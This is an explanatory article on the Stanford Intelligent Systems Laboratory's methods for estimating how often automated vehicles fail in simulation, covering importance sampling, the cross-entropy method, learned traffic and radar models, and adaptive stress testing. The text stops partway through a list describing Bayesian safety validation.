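# The Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory's work on estimating how often automated vehicles fail

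## What is a failure probability, and why is it hard to estimate?

The Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL) is a research group in Stanford University's Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics. It develops algorithms for making decisions under uncertainty, mostly for aircraft, cars and other machines whose errors can kill people. It also develops methods for testing these machines before deployment. Its director, Mykel Kochenderfer, joined the Stanford faculty in 2013, according to a biography published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2015). He came from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. His early work there led to the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which detects nearby aircraft and recommends manoeuvres to pilots, according to Stanford University's *Advancing responsible AI in high-stakes environments* (2025).

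The failure probability of an automated car is the chance that a stretch of ordinary driving ends in an event its engineers consider unacceptable, usually a collision. Serious crashes are too rare to measure this probability by driving and counting them. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, call the distance needed for any statistical guarantee prohibitively high. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022) points out that road tests also come late in a car's design and expose people to the danger under study. The lab therefore uses simulation, where crashes are harmless but still rare, and realistic simulation takes a lot of computation. Kochenderfer told Stanford University that engineers end up "running tons and tons of simulations before finding even one failure".

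### Defining the problem

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, set the problem up as follows. The system under test is the driving software whose safety is in question. The lab usually treats it as a black box, which means that testers feed it inputs and watch what it does without using its internal workings. (White-box methods do use the internals and can sometimes prove that no failure exists, but they scale badly to large systems.)

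A simulation advances in small time steps. At each step, the software receives an observation, such as the measured position of a pedestrian, and picks an action, such as braking. The simulation's random inputs are called disturbances, and they include errors in sensor readings and sudden changes in a pedestrian's speed. Engineers choose a probability for each disturbance from recorded data or expert judgement. These probabilities, together with the starting conditions, determine how likely each complete run of the simulation is. The resulting distribution over runs, called the nominal distribution, p, represents what the engineers expect in real operation.

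A function f then scores each run τ by how close it came to failure, and the run is a failure if the score reaches a threshold γ. For collisions, testers commonly use the miss distance, the closest approach between two road users. Since f has to grow with danger, one can set f to minus the miss distance and γ to zero. The failure probability is the expected value, under p, of an indicator that equals 1 for a failing run and 0 for any other:

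μ = E_p[ 1{f(τ) ≥ γ} ]

The failure distribution gives the relative likelihood of each way of failing. It is p restricted to the runs that fail, divided by μ so that it sums to one. Both μ and the failure distribution depend on p as well as on the software. If the engineers change their assumptions about pedestrians, μ changes even though the driving code stays the same.

### Three tasks, and the tools for them

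Estimating μ is one of several things a tester might want. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey by members of the lab and a NASA researcher that appeared in a journal in 2021, distinguish three tasks:

- Falsification: find any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail.
- Most-likely failure analysis: among all failing sequences, find the one with the highest probability under p.
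- Failure probability estimation: compute μ.

Falsification suits aviation, where a single example of failure may be reason enough to redesign. It is a weak test for cars because, as the survey's lead author Anthony Corso told Stanford HAI, one can always find some pathological situation in city traffic that ends in a crash. Finding the most likely failure is more useful because it shows a design team what to fix first, but it doesn't show how likely the car is to fail overall. A car with one fairly likely way of crashing may be safer than a car with a thousand slightly less likely ones. Only the failure probability, μ, accounts for all of them, which is why Corso and colleagues connect it with acceptance and certification.

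They also compared nine existing tools. Seven could only falsify. The lab's own AST Toolbox could also search for the most likely failure, and the commercial TrustworthySearch API could also estimate a failure probability.

That gap has narrowed. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues released open-source code for all three tasks with *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), and Delecki and colleagues released theirs for probability estimation. The lab's textbook, *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, includes implementations for both falsification and failure probability estimation. The driverless-truck developer Kodiak describes its own probabilistic risk assessment as a core part of its safety case. None of these is a general tool that can estimate μ for any driving system. The main case study of Moss and colleagues,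 for instance, was an aircraft runway detector with only two inputs, the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway, whereas a driving simulation may have several disturbances at every time step.

### Monte Carlo estimation

The simplest way to estimate μ, called Monte Carlo estimation, is to run the simulator N times with disturbances drawn from the nominal distribution and take the fraction of runs that fail. It requires no knowledge of how failures happen, and its error is easy to calculate.

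Each run contributes a 1 with probability μ and a 0 otherwise, so the contribution of one run has variance μ(1 − μ). Averaging N independent runs divides the variance by N. The relative error, meaning the standard deviation of the estimate divided by μ itself, is then

√( μ(1 − μ)/N ) / μ = √( (1 − μ)/(Nμ) ) ≈ 1/√(Nμ)

The approximation holds when μ is small. *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* (Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, 2013) gives the same expression and an example in which estimating a probability of one in a million with a relative error of 1% takes ten billion runs. The product Nμ is the expected number of failures, so a relative error of 10% always requires about 100 failures, and rarer failures take more runs to observe.

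In a toy example, the only disturbance is a single number x from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The system fails whenever x exceeds 4, so f(x) = x and γ = 4. The failure probability is about 0.0000317, or roughly one run in 32,000. For a 10% relative error, Monte Carlo needs 100/0.0000317 runs, or about 3.2 million, which would take about five weeks at one second per simulation. At μ = 10⁻⁹, which Delecki and colleagues use as their example of a very rare failure, the same precision would take 100 billion runs.

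### Importance sampling

Importance sampling shortens the wait by simulating the wrong distribution on purpose. The tester draws runs from a proposal distribution q under which failures are common, then scales each failing run down by the amount that q exaggerates it:

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ w(τᵢ) · 1{f(τᵢ) ≥ γ}, with weight w(τ) = p(τ)/q(τ)

If a crash is 1,000 times as likely under q as under p, it turns up 1,000 times too often, and its weight of 1/1,000 corrects for this exactly. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning right on average, as long as q gives a positive probability to every failing run that has one under p. A crash that q can never produce is missing from the sum, and weighting can't correct for that.

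In the toy system a natural choice for q is a bell curve of the same width centred at 4. Dividing one bell curve by the other gives the weight

w(x) = exp(8 − 4x)

About half of all draws now fail. A draw at 4 has a weight of about 0.000335, and a draw at 5 has a weight of about 0.000006, which is smaller because q increases the probability of 5 by a larger factor. The variance of a single weighted draw is about 4.5 times μ². A 10% relative error therefore requires 4.5/0.01, or about 450, runs, about 7,000 times fewer than Monte Carlo.

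The best possible q is the failure distribution, which equals p(τ)/μ on the failing runs and zero elsewhere. Every draw from it fails and has the same weight, μ, so the variance is zero and, as Sarkar and Czarnecki note, a single sample would give the exact answer. Nobody can write this distribution down in advance, because its formula contains μ, the number being estimated, and because a tester learns which runs fail only by simulating them. It still serves as a target, since the closer q comes to it, the fewer runs the estimate takes.

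### When the proposal misses a way of failing

If the toy system fails below −4 as well as above 4, its true failure probability doubles by symmetry, to about 0.0000633. The system now has two failure modes, or distinct ways of failing, like a car that another vehicle may hit from the right or from the left.

The proposal centred at 4 still gives an unbiased estimate, because a bell curve is positive everywhere, but it is useless in practice. A draw from it falls below −4 with a probability of about 6 in 10¹⁶, so a tester who makes 450 runs will almost certainly find failures on one side only and report about 0.0000317, half the true value. The estimate is unbiased only because each of the rare draws below −4 would carry a weight of more than 26 billion. Because of these draws, a 10% relative error would require around 10¹⁷ runs, compared with 1.6 million for plain Monte Carlo.

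This is dangerous because nothing in the sample shows that the estimate is wrong. The observed weights look well behaved, and an error bar computed from them will still be close to 10%. A tester who doesn't already know about the second failure mode has no reason to doubt the estimate, which makes the car look safer than it is. A proposal made of two equal bell curves, one at 4 and one at −4, solves the problem and again needs only about 450 runs, but choosing it requires knowing where both modes are.

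Longer simulations make this problem worse. A driving simulation has disturbances at every time step, and a run's weight is the product of the ratios at each step. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 100 steps, the weight is nearly 14,000, and a few such runs can dominate the estimate. Delecki and colleagues say the variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions, although a well-designed proposal can reduce this growth.

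### The cross-entropy method

For the toy system a person can see where to put the proposal. For a driving simulator somebody has to search for it, and the standard procedure is the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in the late 1990s. The tester first picks a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, such as bell curves with an adjustable centre. The aim is to find the member of the family closest to the failure distribution, where "closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions. The difficulty is that at the start no run fails, so there is nothing to fit. The method gets around this by starting with an easier definition of failure and tightening it, as Kroese and colleagues lay out:

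1. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal, which in the first round is the nominal distribution, and compute f for each.
2. Keep the runs nearest to failure, typically the top 1% to 10%. The lowest score among them becomes a provisional threshold. If it is already above γ, use γ.
3. Refit the proposal to the kept runs, giving each run its importance weight, p divided by the current proposal.
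4. If the provisional threshold is still below γ, return to step 1 with the new proposal, which will yield runs closer to failure and so a higher threshold.
5. Once the threshold reaches γ, draw a fresh and usually much larger batch from the final proposal and compute the importance sampling estimate.

The weights in step 3 move the proposal towards runs that are both close to failure and likely under p. Without them, it would move towards whatever extreme runs it had just generated.

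In the one-sided toy system, using bell curves of fixed width and keeping the top 10% of each large batch gives provisional thresholds of about 1.28, then 3.04, then 4. The centre of the proposal moves from 0 to 1.75, then 3.32 and finally 4.23. After these three rounds of fitting, the proposal is about as good as the one chosen by hand.

Real problems yield smaller gains than the factor of 7,000 in one dimension, though the gains are often still useful. Kroese and colleagues used the method to estimate how often a project with ten activities of random length would run past a far-off deadline. A final batch of a million samples gave a probability of 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 2%, compared with 60% for Monte Carlo with the same number of samples. Y. Kim and Kochenderfer applied the method to aircraft collision avoidance in 2016. For cars, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing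 via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) reports 3 to 10 times as many dangerous scenarios as Monte Carlo, and a variance 2 to 16 times smaller. One of its estimates, from 50,000 samples, was 5.87 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 1.82 × 10⁻⁵. This is a relative error of 31%, compared with about 58% for Monte Carlo by the formula above.

The method also needs a graded score. If the simulator returns only "failed" or "did not fail", the method can't identify near misses to keep or raise its threshold. Moss and colleagues used a different approach for their runway detector because of this restriction. The method also becomes unreliable as the number of random inputs grows. With 80 inputs, Kroese and colleagues typically got 3 × 10⁻²⁸ for a probability whose true value was 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸.

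Several failure modes also cause a problem if the proposal is a single bell curve, because it has only one centre. In the two-sided toy system, with the absolute value of x as the score, the kept runs lie at both ends and their weighted average is near zero, so a bell curve of fixed width stays where it started and the threshold stops rising. If the width can change too, then with enough runs the curve spreads to cover both sides, with a standard deviation of about 4.2. But two thirds of the draws then land in the safe middle, and getting to a 10% error takes about 1,750 runs, compared with 450 for the pair of bell curves. In a simulation with hundreds of disturbances, nearly all the draws can land in the safe region between two failure modes.

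Small batches can lose a mode. If a tester draws 50 runs and keeps five, there is a one in sixteen chance that all five lie on the same side. The refitted curve is then narrow and centered on that side, so later batches contain almost no runs from the other side, and the importance weights cannot correct for runs that were never drawn. A mode can also be lost without bad luck if near misses are much more common on the left than on the right, because those on the left will dominate the early rounds even when collisions are equally likely on both sides.

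## Where do the simulated traffic, drivers and sensor errors come from?

Monte Carlo estimation, importance sampling and the cross-entropy method all take the nominal distribution p as given. For road traffic, building p means deciding how likely each arrangement of cars is, how the other drivers behave and how often the sensors are wrong. Tim Wheeler, one of Kochenderfer's doctoral students, covered scenes, drivers and radar in his thesis, *Automotive safety validation in simulation* (2018). The thesis also covers a way to speed up testing by importance sampling over clusters of critical situations.

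The three models enter the probability of a run as factors:

p(τ) = P(first scene) × ∏ₜ P(sensor readings at t | traffic so far) × P(drivers' actions at t | traffic so far)

An error in any factor causes an error in the failure probability μ that running more simulations doesn't reduce. If the real disturbance in the one-sided toy system has a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, μ is about 0.000138 rather than 0.0000317. A tester who assumes a standard deviation of 1 will still get the lower figure, and more simulations will only make that estimate more precise.

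Errors also multiply over time. If a driver model gives hard braking half its true probability at every time step, and there are ten steps per second, it makes half a second of hard braking (five steps) 32 times too rare.

### Scenes

A run begins with a scene: the positions, speeds and headings of all vehicles on a stretch of road at one instant. In *Initial Scene Configurations for Highway Traffic Propagation*, Wheeler, Kochenderfer and Robbel (2015) argued that the starting scenes must represent real traffic for the simulated risk to be accurate. They fitted four models of increasing complexity to the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) data, a public set of vehicle trajectories from the US Federal Highway Administration. NGSIM contains 45 minutes of driving on each of two Californian highways, US 101 in Los Angeles and Interstate 80 in the San Francisco Bay Area, with positions recorded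 ten times a second. The stretches are only about 640 and 500 metres long, but their traffic ranges from free-flowing to fully congested.

Scenes are awkward to model because they have no fixed size. One may contain six cars and the next forty, so a distribution over a fixed list of numbers can't describe both. Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2016), in *Factor graph scene distributions for automotive safety analysis*, used factor graphs instead. A factor graph, as *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (2026) defines it, shows how a function splits into a product of smaller functions, each of a few variables. For traffic, these local functions score each vehicle's speed, its position in the lane and the gap to its neighbours. For cars in a single lane, the structure is roughly

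p(scene) = (1/Z) × ∏ᵢ φ_speed(i) · φ_lane(i) × ∏ᵢ φ_gap(i, car ahead of i)

Each φ is a non-negative score, higher for more common values. The scores don't have to be probabilities because the constant Z rescales their products so that the probabilities of all possible scenes sum to one.

Three cars in a lane have three speed scores, three lane-position scores and two gap scores. A fourth car adds one of each but no new function to learn, since the same φ_speed applies to every car, so the model can handle any number of vehicles. It can also handle arbitrary roads because it measures gaps along the lane and offsets from the lane's centre, which make sense on bends as well as straights. The functions were fitted to data from two Californian highways, and only data from other places can show whether they give the right frequencies there.

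Nobody can compute Z for a realistic scene, since that would mean summing over every possible arrangement of cars. A standard way to sample without it is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. Start with any plausible scene, such as a recorded one.
2. Propose a small random change, such as moving one car forward by two metres.
3. Divide the new scene's product of scores by the old one's. Z cancels, and so does every score that doesn't involve the moved car.
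4. If the ratio is above one, accept the change. Otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the ratio.
5. Repeat many times, and keep scenes that are far enough apart in the sequence to be nearly independent.

If the move cuts the score for the gap ahead from 0.8 to 0.2 and raises the score for the gap behind from 0.5 to 0.6, the ratio is 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3, and the algorithm accepts the move 30% of the time. In the long run, scenes appear with the frequencies given by p.

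The main alternative is a Bayesian network, which gives each variable a probability that depends on a few "parent" variables. One can then sample the variables in order, without computing Z or making a long chain of small changes. *Learning to Collide* (2020), from another group, starts with a product of scores like the one above and then uses human knowledge of traffic to turn it into a Bayesian network. However, the modeler must decide which variables depend on which others. This is easy for a car's speed and its lane, but less natural for forty cars that all influence one another.

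### Radar errors

A sensor model gives the probability of each sensor reading in a given scene. Radar is hard to model because its signals bounce off several surfaces, interfere with one another and return from roadside clutter, sometimes causing detections of objects that aren't there. Engineers can calculate these effects by tracing the paths of the radio waves, but correct results require scene geometry accurate to the square millimetre and far too much computation for real-time simulation. According to *Deep Stochastic Radar Models* (Wheeler, Holder and colleagues, 2017), commercial software for virtual test driving used idealised sensors at the time.

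They trained a neural network to imitate a real radar instead. Its inputs are a map of road and grass areas, a list of objects with their positions, speeds and types, and random noise, which lets one scene produce many different readings. It outputs a 64 × 64 grid of returned power by distance and angle. Training such a network only to minimise its average error tends to blur the output, because averaging the possible readings keeps the error low. The researchers therefore added a second network, trained to distinguish real readings from generated ones, and rewarded the first when the second classified its output as real.

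The data consisted of 47,359 frames from a little over an hour of driving on a German airfield. The targets included a Volkswagen Golf, a metal corner reflector and a car-sized bag of packing pellets. On held-out frames, the network trained with both objectives had an average error of 21.95, against 42.20 for one that output a simple bell curve for each cell. It also matched the real clutter's distance and angle most closely, though a version without the second network matched the clutter's power slightly better.

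These numbers probably overstate the model's performance. The researchers held out a random 10% of frames for testing from recordings made at 12.5 frames per second, so the training set contained near-identical frames recorded 0.08 seconds before or after many of the test frames. All the data came from one runway in sunny weather, and the researchers said that perhaps the greatest limitation was generalising to more complicated surroundings.

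Nothing in the network links the errors in one frame to those in the next, which is a further problem for estimating failure probabilities. Suppose a radar misses a car in 1% of frames and the driving software causes a crash only after three misses in a row. If misses are independent, the chance of three misses in any three frames is one in a million. If a miss usually lasts for several frames, the chance is closer to one in a hundred. A model can therefore reproduce single frames very well and still badly misestimate the probability of a crash.

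### Rule-based drivers

The simplest driver models are formulas. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which traffic researchers published in 2000, sets a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap d to the car ahead and the relative speed r (the speed of the car ahead minus v):

a = a_max × [1 − (v/v_des)⁴ − (d_des/d)²]

d_des = d_min + T·v − v·r / (2√(a_max·b))

Here v_des is the driver's desired speed, d_min is the smallest acceptable gap, T is the smallest acceptable time gap, and b is a comfortable rate of braking. The first formula makes the car speed up on an open road and slow down when the gap is shorter than the desired gap, d_des. The last term of the second formula lengthens the desired gap when the car is closing in on the one ahead.

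A car is travelling at 25 m/s, 30 metres behind another at the same speed. With a minimum gap of 1 metre, a time gap of 0.5 seconds, a_max of 3 m/s², b of 2.5 m/s² and a desired speed of 30 m/s, its desired gap is 13.5 metres and it accelerates at about 0.9 m/s². If the car ahead slows to 20 m/s, the desired gap grows to about 36 metres and the follower brakes at about 2.8 m/s².

A companion model, MOBIL, handles lane changes. It compares the accelerations available in each lane, and a "politeness" parameter sets how much the inconvenience to others counts against the driver's gain.

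Such drivers are smooth and almost never crash, which is a drawback when estimating how often crashes happen. They always see the car ahead and respond correctly, so they show none of the inattention and misjudgement that cause real collisions. Testers can add noise, but the failure probability will then depend on how much they add.

### Cloning, and how small errors compound

Driver models can instead be learned from recordings. Behavioural cloning trains a model to give a high probability to the actions that human drivers took in each situation. Wheeler's thesis includes cloning models built from Bayesian networks, in which a driver's next action might depend on the current speed and the gap ahead. These models captured human behaviour better over short horizons. *Real-Time Prediction of Intermediate-Horizon Automotive Collision Risk* (Wulfe, Chintakindi and colleagues, 2018), a study from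 the lab that also used Bayesian networks, found that simulated collisions could improve predictions of risk in real driving data. Simulated traffic can therefore be useful even when it is imperfect.

Cloning works poorly over longer runs. A car travelling at 25 m/s with its heading off by half a degree drifts sideways by about 0.2 metres per second. This is hardly noticeable after two seconds, but after four or five, a car that started in the middle of a normal lane is crossing the line. A human would have corrected the drift long before, so the recordings contain few examples of cars in that position for the model to learn from. Its next action is worse, which moves the car into a position even rarer in the recordings. This mismatch between the situations in training and those in use is usually called covariate shift.

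### Learning to pass for a human driver

Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, a lab study that Wheeler and Kochenderfer co-wrote with some funding from Ford and Bosch, tackled this with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a method from 2016. GAIL lets the model drive in a simulator during training, so it experiences the results of its own mistakes. It involves two neural networks. The policy is the driver model, which maps observations to a distribution over actions. The discriminator, D, looks at one observation and action at a time and outputs a number near 1 if they seem to come from a human and near 0 if they seem to come from the policy. Training repeats three steps:

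1. The policy drives in the simulator and produces a batch of observations and actions.
2. The discriminator trains on this batch and on recorded human driving until it tells them apart better.
3. The policy receives a reward of −log(1 − D) at each time step, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward over the whole run. The algorithm limits how far the policy can change in one update.

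An action that the discriminator rates at 0.1 gets a reward of about 0.1, and one rated at 0.9 gets about 2.3. This is a "surrogate" reward because it stands in for whatever human drivers care about, which nobody knows how to write down. It is defined in every situation, including those missing from the recordings, so a car drifting towards the edge of the road still gets a signal. Because the policy maximises reward over the whole run, it can learn to brake now to avoid something worse later.

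The policy received 51 input features. Eight described the car and its lane, 40 came from 20 simulated laser beams that each measured the distance and relative speed of the nearest object, and three indicated whether the car was in a collision, off the road or driving backwards. The best version of the policy was recurrent, meaning it kept a memory of earlier observations, which helps when another vehicle passes out of sight. At each time step, the policy output the centre and width of one bell curve for acceleration and another for turn rate, and the simulator drew the action from these.

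The researchers then simulated 1,000 ten-second scenes from NGSIM 20 times with each of several driver models. Cloning predicted human trajectories better than the GAIL policies for up to about two seconds. Over longer runs its errors accumulated, while the GAIL policies stayed on the road and had far fewer collisions. The recurrent GAIL policy came closest to the human rate of lane changes, but it alternated between small left and right turns where a human would have held the wheel still.

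The recurrent GAIL policy came closest of all the models to the human rates of collisions and off-road driving, but it rarely braked hard. Kuefler and colleagues counted any deceleration above 3 m/s² as hard braking, which is well short of an emergency stop. A car that brakes suddenly in front of the system under test can easily cause a collision, so simulated traffic without such cars will make the system look safer than it is. The lack of hard braking can also make the system look less safe, because a simulated driver following the test car may run into it where a human would have stopped. A tester can't simply correct for the bias without knowing which effect is larger.

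Only one car in each simulation followed the driver model, and the rest replayed their recorded movements. The replayed cars could brake to avoid hitting it from behind but didn't otherwise respond, even if it strayed from its recorded path. The rule-based driver, which combined IDM and MOBIL, should not collide, yet it collided about as often as the recurrent GAIL policy. Kuefler and colleagues suggested that the unresponsive traffic explained this. If they are right, most of the collisions they counted for their best model may have been caused by the simulation.

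### Traffic that reacts

The driver model can control all the cars instead, but it performs badly if it was trained to drive a single car among replayed ones. Covariate shift recurs because the surrounding cars no longer drive like the humans it trained with, and because one car's small mistake disrupts the cars around it.

Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, therefore trained one shared policy to drive many cars at once. They added ten cars every 200 rounds of training, then finished with 200 rounds at 100 cars. They tested it in 10,000 simulations of up to 20 seconds, each with the policy controlling 100 cars. The shared policy stayed closer to the human trajectories than the single-car policy did, especially later in the run, and caused fewer collisions and fewer episodes of extreme braking. Both policies deteriorated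 as the number of controlled cars rose, but the single-car policy did so rapidly and the shared policy much more slowly.

A year later, Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, added explicit penalties for bad driving. In one version, the policy received a penalty of 2,000 for a collision or leaving the road and 1,000 for braking harder than 3 m/s². In the other, the maximum penalty was half as large, but the penalties for braking and leaving the road grew gradually as the car approached the braking threshold or the road edge. Both versions further reduced collisions, hard braking and off-road driving. They also brought lane changes, the time gaps between cars and the spread of speeds closer to the human data, although none of these was an explicit target.

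*Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) brings together the single-car, shared and penalised versions. The shared policies largely fix the problem of unresponsive traffic, since up to 100 cars now react to one another. But they were trained on data from the 2000s, which shows humans reacting to other humans and not to an automated car that brakes earlier or merges more cautiously. The 2019 paper left tests with an automated vehicle to future work.

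The penalties can also conflict with the purpose of estimating risk. It's good to remove collisions caused by a clumsy policy, but human drivers do sometimes brake hard and hit each other, and p should include those events at the rate they happen. The 2019 paper shows mathematically that if an absolute ban covers something the human drivers did, the trained policy can't reproduce it. The penalties are finite, so they have a similar but weaker effect. They make traffic more stable over 20 seconds but may worsen the single-car policy's shortage of hard braking.

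Sharing one policy has a similar drawback. Bhattacharyya and colleagues showed that it pushes the model towards an average of the different drivers in the data. The risk from an average driver can differ greatly from the average risk across all drivers. If 1% of drivers tailgate and each has a one in 1,000 chance of hitting the test car, while everyone else's chance is one in a million, the overall chance is about 11 in a million. A simulation in which every driver is mildly impatient could easily put it near one in a million.

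The 2020 paper also describes an attempt to recover individual driving styles, using simulated aggressive, passive, speeding and tailgating drivers on an oval track. Ordinary GAIL kept a driver's style for about ten seconds before drifting towards the average. A version that first inferred the style from a short stretch of the driver's behaviour had the lowest error over 30 seconds. Since the drivers followed IDM with four groups of settings, this was an easier test than real traffic, where styles don't fall into four distinct types.

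### Traffic models since then

These results date from 2015 to 2020, and traffic simulation methods have changed since. *Data-driven Traffic Simulation* (2023), a review of the field, lists the lab's GAIL variants among many other learned models. It notes that GAIL produces a policy but no reward function, which limits learning beyond the situations in the training data. By 2025 many researchers were using much larger networks, often transformers like those in language models, that learn from city driving and predict the movements of all road users together.

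Larger models make simulated traffic look more realistic, but estimating a failure probability also requires dangerous situations to occur at the right rate, and researchers are still working on that. *Generation and Validation of Representative Pre-Crash Scenarios* (Wu, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, deals with the moments before a crash. Reichenbächer (2025), working with Mercedes-Benz, modelled the joint distribution of the quantities that define a driving scenario, fitting the distribution of each quantity separately from the way they vary together. The way they vary together matters because dangerous situations are usually combinations. If a very short gap and a very high closing speed each occur in 1% of cases, treating them as independent gives the combination a probability of one in 10,000. The real figure could be much lower if drivers who approach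 fast leave more room, or much higher if the same few drivers approach fast and leave short gaps.

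## How does the lab find rare failures and estimate their probability?

Once the lab has a nominal distribution, it must find the few runs that end in a crash and estimate their total probability. Its early methods searched for the single most likely crash, and later ones estimated the probability of all crashes together.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. Researchers first applied it to aircraft collision avoidance, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to cars. AST treats the search as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. In AST, the agent is an adversary that controls the disturbances, and the car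 is part of its environment.

In their test, a car with a desired speed of 25 miles per hour approaches a crosswalk. At each time step the adversary picks six numbers for each pedestrian: two for the pedestrian's acceleration and four for the errors in the car's measurements of position and velocity. The car uses a version of the Intelligent Driver Model that brakes for the nearest pedestrian in the road and ignores anyone who hasn't yet stepped off the kerb. The adversary's reward has three cases:

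- If the car hits a pedestrian, the reward is 0 and the run ends.
- If time runs out without a collision, it is −10,000 − 1,000 × (the distance in metres between the car and the nearest pedestrian).
- At every other step it is −log(1 + M), where M measures how far the disturbance is from its average, in standard deviations.

Because of the large penalty, almost any run with a collision scores higher than a run without one. The distance term helps early in the search, when every run is safe, because a run that ends two metres from the pedestrian scores 3,000 more than one that ends five metres away. The last term steers the search towards ordinary behaviour.

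Koren and colleagues compared two search algorithms. Monte Carlo tree search builds a branching tree of disturbance sequences and explores the promising ones further, while deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to pick the disturbances. Both found collisions in all three versions of the scenario. With two pedestrians, reinforcement learning needed about a million simulator steps, while tree search needed 1.6 billion. The gap was much smaller in the easiest version, at 800,000 steps against 1.85 million.

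The −log(1 + M) term is only a stand-in for probability, so the run with the highest reward is not always the most likely failure. Under a bell curve, ten disturbances of one standard deviation each are far more likely than one disturbance of ten standard deviations. Yet the reward is higher for the single large disturbance, at −2.4 compared with −6.9 for the ten small ones.

Many of the crashes were also of little use to engineers. In two of the three versions, the pedestrian was to blame because they turned towards the oncoming car. Only the third exposed a fault in the software, which ignored people approaching the kerb and so left the car too little time to stop. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) therefore counted a collision only if the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a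 formal model of how drivers should respond to danger. In most of the crashes they then found, the car had behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run. AST also tended to keep finding the same kind of crash, so they added a bonus for crashes unlike those already found.

Finding the most likely failure does not give the failure probability, μ. In the toy system that fails when a standard normal disturbance exceeds 4, the most likely failure is at 4. A second system that fails only when the disturbance is between 4 and 4.001 has the same most likely failure, but its failure probability is over 200 times smaller.

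### Sampling clusters and working backwards from crashes

In *Critical Factor Graph Situation Clusters for Accelerated Automotive Safety Validation* (2019), Wheeler and Kochenderfer sped up testing by simulating dangerous situations more often. Their method automatically finds critical traffic situations and clusters them by severity and frequency, a job engineers often do by hand. The tester then samples from these clusters and corrects the result with importance weights.

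Choosing the situation may not be enough, because a crash can also depend on an unlikely series of actions within it. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, derived the best way to sample those actions. Let v(s) be the probability that a run now in state s will end in failure. If the disturbances are the only source of randomness, the ideal proposal draws disturbance x with probability

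q(x | s) = p(x | s) · v(s′) / v(s)

where s′ is the state that x leads to. Suppose another driver suddenly accelerates with a probability of 0.01, and this raises the chance of a crash from 0.001 to 0.05. The proposal then makes the driver accelerate with a probability of 0.01 × 0.05/0.001 = 0.5. Over a whole failing run, the v terms cancel except for the last, which is 1, and the first, which is μ. The run therefore has probability p(τ)/μ, which is exactly the failure distribution.

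Dynamic programming calculates v by working backwards. It sets v to 1 at a collision and 0 at a safe ending, then sets v in each earlier state to the average of v over the states that could follow, weighted by their probability. This requires a table of states. Corso and colleagues gave each vehicle 900 possible states, so a pair has 810,000 and five vehicles have about 590 trillion. They therefore made a separate table for each pairing of the test car with another vehicle, and trained a neural network to combine the tables' predictions.

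The lab tested this method on a car turning left onto a two-lane road. With one other vehicle, 16.7% of its runs ended in a collision, compared with 0.8% for Monte Carlo and 0.9% for the cross-entropy method. With four other vehicles, the figures were 22.2%, 0.11% and 0.27%. In one crash, another driver signalled a turn but went straight on, and the test car pulled out in front of it.

These percentages measure how efficiently each method finds crashes. Only the Monte Carlo figures are estimates of μ, and Corso and colleagues left a low-variance estimate from their method to future work. Every sample from the ideal proposal would end in a crash, so the tables and the network were still rough approximations of it. To keep the five-vehicle problem manageable, Corso and colleagues let only one vehicle deviate at each time step, which excludes any crash that requires two drivers to do something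 unusual at the same moment.

### Learning the proposal

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses neural networks instead of a table, which can't cover continuous positions and speeds in any detail. The more accurate of the paper's two algorithms trains a network that maps the current state to a distribution over disturbances. As in the cross-entropy method, training starts with a definition of failure that is easy to meet, then tightens it.

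The test system was an inverted pendulum, a pole that a controller tries to keep upright against random pushes. The pole can fall left or right, so there are two failure modes. With continuous disturbances and 50,000 runs, a single proposal tended to find only one of them, and its average error was 51% of the true probability. Training two proposals together cut this to 10%, because each specialised in one direction. The weights divide p by the average of the two proposals, so a run that is rare under one but common under the other doesn't get a very large weight.

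A tester has to choose the number of proposals without knowing how many failure modes there are. Four proposals did slightly worse than two, at 14%. Both algorithms also failed in early experiments with many disturbances per time step, which is a more serious limitation for driving.

### Replacing most of the runs with a cheap model

Fifty thousand runs is too many if each takes minutes. Bayesian safety validation, the method of Moss and colleagues, spends a small number of runs on building a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts whether the system will fail for a given input. They used a Gaussian process, which also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. Each round adds three runs:

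- one where the surrogate is most uncertain
- one near the predicted boundary between failure and safety
- one from the predicted failure region, chosen in proportion to its nominal probability

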